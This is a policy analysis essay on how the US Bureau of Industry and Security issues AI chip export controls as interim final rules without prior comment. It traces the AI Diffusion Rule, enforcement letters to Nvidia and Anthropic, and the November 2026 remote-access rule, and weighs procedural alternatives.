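In 2022 BIS justified its speed by citing the urgent need to counter China's actions. The same urgency is harder to see in a licence requirement for Portugal. Glueck noted that the draft cited two government threat assessments, neither of which named Portugal as a country of concern. SIA added that the controls would cover older chips used in gaming, education and agriculture.

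Supporters of worldwide controls answer that restricted chips reach China through other countries. On 2 January 2025 the House China Select Committee (2025) wrote to Raimondo that China was using foreign subsidiaries and remote cloud services to access American chips, and that the United States needed a "global answer". If smugglers can move their business between countries, a published draft rule covering any of those countries would give them useful warning.

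This is a good reason to act quickly in countries where diversion is likely, but it does not explain why a quota system for more than a hundred others could not wait a few months. In the November 2026 rule, BIS added licence requirements for only five more countries (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil), where it considered the risk of diversion higher. It exempted chips going to American-owned companies there if the exporter met certain reporting requirements.

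BIS could have divided the AI Diffusion Rule in a similar way, by imposing immediate controls on the riskiest destinations and proposing rules for the rest. Some smuggling would probably have shifted to the countries left out of the immediate controls while the proposal was pending. That harm would have been fairly small compared with the 120 days of freer buying that BIS allowed everywhere.

### A rule left for the next president

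Trump took office a week after BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule. The six associations complained to Biden that any "outright mistakes" would be left to an administration "which has had no hand in developing them". The Washington Times (2025) reported that Biden's team wanted the next administration to work from its blueprint.

The policy's defence is that it was not a last-minute invention. The law firm Gibson Dunn, in *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), described it as the product of a broad interagency process and expected the concerns behind it to motivate Trump's officials too. Raimondo had also invited the new administration to change the policy.

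An interim final rule does not bind a successor very tightly, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can use section 1762 to undo a rule as well as make one. In September 2025, for example, BIS issued an interim final rule extending its restrictions to affiliates of companies on the Entity List. About six weeks later, it suspended the rule for a year. In November 2026, it prolonged the suspension through its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), again citing its power to act without prior comment.

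More importantly, a proposed rule would have had no effect if the new officials did nothing, whereas the duties in the AI Diffusion Rule would have begun on 15 May unless they stepped in. Exporters had to prepare for that date without knowing whether the officials would act. A proposal would have been fairer for a policy that both administrations considered important but not immediately necessary.

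### Comments as a check on BIS

Congress ruled out ordinary court review, so a comment period would be outsiders' main formal chance to challenge a chip rule before it binds them. The objectors of 2025 barely made this argument, perhaps because they cared more about stopping one rule than reforming the system. It is still one of the better reasons to change the procedure, since it applies even when BIS has its facts right.

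But the lack of court review also makes proposing rules first less effective, because no court could make BIS read comments it took voluntarily. The comments would still reach officials before they had committed to a rule, and the public could see what changed between the draft and the final text.

Defenders can argue that oversight by Congress substitutes for review by the courts. Cantwell and Cruz complained that the administration had not consulted Congress, according to *Senators urge Biden to reconsider AI chip export limit* (2024), a machine-assisted report by Investing.com. Their complaint does not show that BIS broke its duty to notify Congress in advance, because ECRA directs that notice to two other committees. Members of those committees can question officials in hearings, but they usually depend on companies and experts to tell them what is wrong with a technical rule.

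Companies with good contacts already get something like a comment period. Glueck discussed details of the AI Diffusion Rule eight days before BIS issued it, so he had evidently seen a draft or a full account of one. He wrote that the rule would take effect 60 days after publication, but the issued version gave companies 120 days to comply. Industry complaints may have led BIS to add the extra time, though it could have had other reasons. A published draft would have given smaller companies, foreign buyers and supporters of tighter controls the same chance to comment before the rule was issued.

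### Rules that Commerce proposed first

Commerce proposed three other technology rules in 2024. One restricted Chinese and Russian technology in internet-connected vehicles. Another would have made cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report when those customers trained certain large AI models. A third would have required developers of the most powerful AI models to report regularly to the government. None used ECRA as its legal authority, so Commerce could not use the exemption in section 1762.

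| Rule | Proposed | Comments due | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Connected vehicles | 26 Sept 2024 | 28 Oct 2024 | Final rule on 16 Jan 2025 |
| Customer identification for cloud providers | 29 Jan 2024 | 29 Apr 2024 | Not final when Biden left office |
| Reporting by AI developers | 11 Sept 2024 | 11 Oct 2024 | Not final when Biden left office |

The vehicle rule shows that Commerce can move quickly even with a comment period. It went from proposal to final rule in 112 days, slightly less than the 120 days that companies had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. In the final version, Commerce put off regulating heavy trucks and buses because their supply chains are complicated, which is the kind of adjustment SIA wanted for chips.

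The vehicle rule has problems as a model for chip controls. Commerce had published an advance notice on 1 March 2024, almost seven months before it proposed the rule. The vehicle restrictions begin with the 2027 model year, and buyers have less reason to rush purchases before then, whereas a Chinese company can store AI chips and memory for years. The final rule also appeared four days before Trump's inauguration, so a comment period does not prevent last-minute rulemaking.

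The two unfinished rules show the risk of delay. One would have required AI developers to report quarterly to the Commerce Department, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked for annual reports instead. The department had little more than three months to consider such requests before Trump took office and revoked the executive order behind the rule. Anyone who thought the reports essential would say the procedure failed, but someone worried about binding the next administration would say it worked.

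### Other ways to hear from companies

BIS could learn much of what it needs from an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, in which an agency describes a problem and asks questions before it drafts any rules. BIS might have asked how often wafers cross borders, or how many chips data centres replace each year. The answers could have exposed the double counting, and buyers would have learned the subject of the rule but not its thresholds or dates.

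A proposal with a short comment period, perhaps 30 days, would let people point out problems in the actual text before it took effect. Thirty days is tight for a rule of more than 200 pages, especially for small companies without export lawyers. BIS would also have to finish the rule soon after comments closed, or buyers would still have extra time to buy chips before the controls took effect.

For controls where even a month's warning would do harm, BIS could consult its technical advisory committees in confidence. ECRA already allows for these panels of outside experts. The *Bureau of Industry and Security License Administration Enhancement Act*, which Representative Michael McCaul introduced in the US House of Representatives in April 2026, would strengthen the committees. Security experts, industry specialists and academics would hold equal shares of the seats. Members would sign binding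 non-disclosure agreements and meet at least every 120 days, and Congress would receive the minutes.

Confidential consultation would probably catch many technical errors. But it would be unfair if a company with an employee on the committee learned about a control months before its competitors, which could happen. A non-disclosure agreement can stop a member from warning customers, but it is harder to ensure that nobody at the member's company acts on the information. Meetings every four months would also be too slow for an urgent rule unless BIS could call extra ones.

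Finally, BIS could issue a rule that takes effect immediately but expires after, say, 180 days unless BIS reads the comments and reissues it. Buyers would get no warning, so they would have less chance to stockpile chips. The deadline would also give officials a reason to return to the rule and correct mistakes, which the present system does not. BIS might still renew the rule unchanged, and companies could lose sales in the first six months. But for a sudden ban on shipments to China, this looks like the best compromise.

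### Letters instead of rules

If Congress made rulemaking slower, BIS might make fewer rules and send more is-informed letters to individual companies. These letters can replace rules more easily in the AI chip market than in most others because Nvidia sells most of the chips, so one letter to Nvidia can restrict much of what a general rule would.

BIS has twice used such letters to impose major restrictions on Nvidia's sales. In August 2022 it told Nvidia that the company needed a licence to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China and Russia. The public learned of this when Nvidia disclosed it to investors, and BIS published its first general chip rule about six weeks later. In April 2025 BIS required a licence for the H20, a less powerful chip Nvidia designed for China to comply with the existing limits. Nvidia said it expected up to $5.5 billion in charges as a result. BIS did not publish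 a rule setting out the new limit.

In June 2026, the Commerce Department extended the method to AI models with a letter ordering Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) reported that Anthropic then disabled access to two models and that the government had not made the order public. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a House committee that the letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). An interim final rule is much more open, because it at least gives everyone the same text and the government's reasons, and it invites comments.

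No bill before Congress appears to require notice and comment for chip controls. McCaul's bill would make BIS review its January 2025 due diligence rule and report to Congress within 120 days, but would not require BIS to issue a final version of the rule. By 23 June 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved the bill, and Senators Kevin Cramer and Andy Kim had introduced a Senate version (O'Kane 2026, *Licence Enhancement Act passes House Foreign Affairs Committee*).

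O'Kane describes the bill as requiring BIS to publish or end each is-informed letter within 60 days. In the text McCaul introduced, however, the 60 days run from the date BIS issues a licence or other authorisation under the letter, not from the date of the letter. If BIS refused every application, it could arguably keep the letter in force indefinitely without publishing it.

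## What happened to the rules after they were issued

The record since 2022 partly supports both sides of the argument. Comments led BIS to fix unclear definitions and at least one plain mistake, but they seldom persuaded it to drop a control it wanted. The rules aimed mainly at China have survived with amendments. BIS abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule and suspended another broad rule, both mostly for political reasons.

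### What the first comments changed

The Bureau of Industry and Security received 43 comments covering 78 topics on the October 2022 rule. It answered them on 17 October 2023, 375 days after releasing the rule, in two new interim final rules, one on chips and the other on chipmaking equipment.

The most important correction changed how BIS measured chip performance. The 2022 rule relied partly on trillions of operations per second, but a commenter pointed out that BIS had not defined an "operation" and that the industry had no consistent definition. BIS agreed and, with help from one of its technical advisory committees, switched to total processing performance (TPP), the unit it later used for the AI Diffusion Rule's national allowances. Companies had been applying a chip control with an ambiguous central measure for about 13 months by the time the change took effect.

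The 2022 rule also covered any product elsewhere on the Commerce Control List that performed as well as a restricted chip or computer. Companies' compliance systems sort products by their entry on the list, so several commenters asked BIS to name the entries it meant, and BIS named nine.

Another commenter noticed that companies now needed a licence to share certain computer technology with any country except Canada, and suspected that this was an accident. BIS confirmed that it had not intended the requirement, which had been in force for the same 13 months.

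BIS was less willing to narrow the controls when companies asked. It refused to exempt civilian products that contained a single restricted chip, or to drop the least sensitive goods from its foreign direct product rules. When one commenter asked BIS to let companies use licence exceptions for equipment they had lawfully exported before October 2022, BIS replied that it no longer supported the use of that equipment in China. It did narrow the limits on Americans' support for Chinese chip production, partly by writing its earlier guidance into the regulations.

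At the same time, BIS extended the chip controls from China and Macau to several other groups of countries. BIS made many significant revisions, though Estevez had predicted in December 2022 that there would be none, and the biggest ones made the controls stricter.

A comment period before the rule would probably have produced similar technical fixes and refusals. The main difference is that companies would not have had to comply with flawed rules in the meantime. This mattered because some companies stopped exporting until they could work out what the rules meant, according to *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*, a December 2024 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

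In its replies, BIS agreed that taking comments before imposing controls is beneficial and can reduce unintended consequences, but said national security had required it to act quickly in 2022. It also denied having broken with past practice. BIS had proposed rules during an earlier reform, when goods were moving from the State Department's control to its own and so were already restricted. Before that, it wrote, it had issued the "vast majority" of its rules as direct final or interim final rules. If so, the trade associations exaggerated in January 2025 when they called the procedure unprecedented, although BIS had not used it before for anything like a worldwide licensing system for AI chips.

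### Slower answers in the next round

BIS (2023) gave the public until 17 January 2024 to comment on the October 2023 rules. It released corrections and clarifications on 29 March, just ten weeks after that deadline, according to Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Corrections Rule* (2024). But BIS had answered only some of the comments, and GAO found that it was still reviewing the rest in October 2024, nine months after the deadline. The corrections were also issued as an interim final rule, so this was the second time in a row that BIS had answered comments on interim final rules by issuing more interim final rules.

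GAO analysed 145 comments on the 2022 and 2023 rules, working from BIS's own summaries, and sorted the complaints into ten groups. One complaint was that companies had no time to understand the rules or point out unintended consequences before BIS could enforce them. GAO also interviewed four chip companies, two industry associations and a lawyer the companies had hired. Some said BIS had become better at dealing with such problems, and some suggested it go back to issuing proposed rules. BIS officials said they might keep using interim final rules. Because GAO held so few interviews, its report is better evidence of what companies complained about than of how common each complaint was.

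According to the report, BIS officials said they began work on the first rule in the spring of 2022, about six months before its release. They consulted an advisory committee that includes industry representatives and drew on public comments from 2018 about emerging technologies. BIS therefore had time to ask companies how they measured chip performance.

### How long the rules lasted

| Interim final rule | First major change | Time after issue | Status in December 2026 |
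| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2022 | Revised on 17 Oct 2023 | 375 days | In force, as amended |
| October 2023 (two rules) | Corrected on 29 Mar 2024 | 164 days | In force, as amended |
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | BIS announced on 13 May 2025 that it would not enforce it | 120 days | Mostly rescinded |
| Affiliates of listed companies, September 2025 | Suspended in Nov 2025 | About six weeks | Still suspended |

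BIS used the same procedure for all of these rules, so the procedure alone cannot explain why only some lasted. The two that failed were much broader. The AI Diffusion Rule covered the whole world, and the affiliates rule extended the Entity List to companies that BIS had not named.

### Eighteen months on the books

BIS gave up the AI Diffusion Rule two days before the comment period ended, so it cannot have considered all the comments first. Morrison Foerster described protests from industry and from American partners and allies at the time, and these protests probably mattered more than the formal comments. The double counting that the Semiconductor Industry Association had found in April never needed correcting, because the national allowances would never apply.

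The text of the AI Diffusion Rule stayed in the regulations until 19 November 2026, just over 18 months after the announcement. This caused trouble because the rule had replaced some older requirements, which BIS had to restore in the November 2026 rule. Until then, the regulations still contained a worldwide licence requirement that BIS had promised not to enforce. Morrison Foerster noted particular uncertainty about the parts of the AI Diffusion Rule that had written earlier BIS guidance into law.

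On 31 May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued guidance on which licence requirements still applied. By then there was a dispute over whether the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies had been able to buy chips. In the November rule, BIS treated it as settled that companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China already needed a licence, wherever they were located. That may well be the right reading, but exporters should not have had to wait so long for a clear text on such a basic point.

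BIS dropped the policy because the government changed. Trump's officials disliked the rule and would probably have dropped it even if it had gone through a full comment period. Because it was issued as an interim final rule, they had to undo it, whereas a proposal would have left the older licence requirements in place.

Neither explains the 18 months. BIS could have rescinded the rule immediately, but it had promised a replacement instead and took that long to produce one. A rule adopted after notice and comment could have ended up in the same state if BIS had stopped enforcing it without amending or rescinding it.

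Some of the AI Diffusion Rule survived. BIS kept the licence exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing, but it removed the controls on model weights.

### A rule suspended for bargaining

BIS suspended the September 2025 affiliates rule until 9 November 2026, "absent a future extension". National Law Review's *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension* suggested that this wording left the rule available as a bargaining tool in trade talks with China. BIS extended the suspension in November 2026.

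The interim final rule procedure let BIS impose a far-reaching control without warning and withdraw it just as easily when the government's priorities changed. This flexibility is useful in a negotiation, but it leaves companies that have started checking who owns their foreign customers unsure whether the work will be needed. Public comments might have improved the rule, but companies still would not have known what the two governments were going to agree.

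### A final rule with no proposal

BIS has also used a procedure that can give the public even less say. On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia would be allowed to ship some advanced chips to China, according to Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026). On 15 January 2026, 38 days later, BIS stopped presuming that it would deny these licences and began considering them case by case. Exporters had to meet conditions such as showing that American buyers had enough supply and having the chips tested in the United States. The new policy covers Nvidia's H200, among other chips, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*.

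This was a final rule, apparently issued without a proposal. ECRA lets BIS issue a final rule without first proposing it or ever asking for comments, so a ban on interim final rules would achieve little unless Congress also required BIS to propose its rules.

The January 2026 rule also weakens the claim that BIS skips proposed rules because it fears stockpiling. The rule loosened controls, so buyers had no reason to stockpile chips before it took effect. BIS could have published the conditions in draft and asked whether the testing would work or whether the supply requirement made sense, without giving Chinese buyers any advantage. Supporters of strict controls would also have had a chance to object. Nvidia would have lost some sales during the delay, but the delay would not have harmed national security in the way BIS usually describes.

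### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The newest rule, issued in November 2026, tests the case for speed more directly. Chinese companies can use American chips without importing them by renting time on computers in other countries. The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if the supplier knows that the data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies with a headquarters or parent in China or another arms-embargoed country. That threshold is about 1.5% of what the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed most countries to import over three years.

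In response to the October 2022 rule, a commenter warned that Chinese users could use cloud services to move their work to computers elsewhere. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replied in October 2023 that it shared the concern, and it invited further comments. BIS issued the new control more than three years after that reply. It called the control "a logical extension of existing controls", which sounds more like completing a policy than responding to an emergency, though ECRA does not require an emergency.

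The argument that a comment period gives buyers time to stockpile is also weaker for rented computing than for chips. A Chinese company that buys chips before a deadline can keep them for years, but it loses access to a rented cluster as soon as the owner has to cut it off. It could still train a model during the comment period, which is a real drawback. The argument is stronger for the other main part of the rule, the new licence requirement for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries, because smugglers there could have bought chips during a comment period and kept them. BIS could have imposed the country controls at once and opened the remote-access controls for comment first.

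Buyers had some warning of the rule. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* described the plan before BIS released the text. The press had also reported in August 2026 that trade groups might see a draft. It is unclear whether they did, but Morrison Foerster found unexpected changes in the rule, which suggests that much of the industry had not seen the whole text.

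The rule seems to have caused no public protest over procedure like the one in January 2025. Supporters praised its substance, and John Moolenaar, chairman of the Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed it as an important step in keeping chips "out of ill-intentioned hands" (*Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). Companies may have found it a bad moment to complain. Dille described the rule as the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang (*Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, 2026). The rule also removed the AI Diffusion Rule and largely spared American-owned companies in the five countries, so the largest American cloud companies had less to object to.

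### Can BIS regulate remote access?

BIS's power to regulate rented computing is in some doubt. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS concluded in 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud is not subject to the EAR, and confirmed this in 2014. Cloud companies built their compliance systems on that understanding. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) reports that the House passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access. Opponents of the rule can argue that the bill would be unnecessary if BIS already had the power, but defenders can reply that legislators often pass bills to remove doubt.

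BIS avoided the most obvious legal problem by regulating the chips rather than their rental. Requiring a licence to ship chips to a data centre with certain customers is similar to its other controls on how buyers use American goods and looks fairly safe legally. The rule is more vulnerable when a data centre already owns its chips and later takes on a Chinese customer. No chip moves, but BIS treats the new use as a transfer that needs a licence.

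A data centre that rents out computing time could counter by citing BIS's replies from October 2023, in which it said that servicing a machine on its owner's premises is not a transfer if the owner keeps possession and control. The company could argue that it keeps both. BIS would answer that the use of the chips has changed, even if their location has not. The company would probably lose in court, because it would have to show that BIS had clearly breached ECRA, not just departed from its earlier opinions.

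Morrison Foerster also found that the rule made "contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centres that had served Chinese companies. If BIS had first issued a proposed rule, companies could have disputed these assertions before BIS made them its official position.

### Who will read the comments

The public has until 19 January 2027 to comment on the November rule. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have until 17 February, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence. BIS could use the four weeks between the two deadlines to correct mistakes in the rule, but it can take up to 90 days to decide on a licence application or refer it to the President, so a data centre that wanted to be sure of an answer in time had to apply almost immediately. The rule applied to new shipments from the first day, with a 30-day allowance for some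 goods already on their way.

Companies have technical points to raise. The threshold covers "linked data centers" as well as single sites, so an operator needs to know when two buildings that share work over a network count as one. Morrison Foerster named this question and the threshold itself as key subjects for comments. BIS got similar questions about measurement wrong in 2022 and corrected the errors a year later.

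It is less clear that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can make such corrections this time. According to GAO, Commerce alone drafted the 2022 and 2023 rules, and the Treasury was one of several departments that reviewed them. BIS says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November 2026 rule. The comments will go to BIS, whose staff may understand a technical objection but need permission from the Treasury and the Council to act on it.
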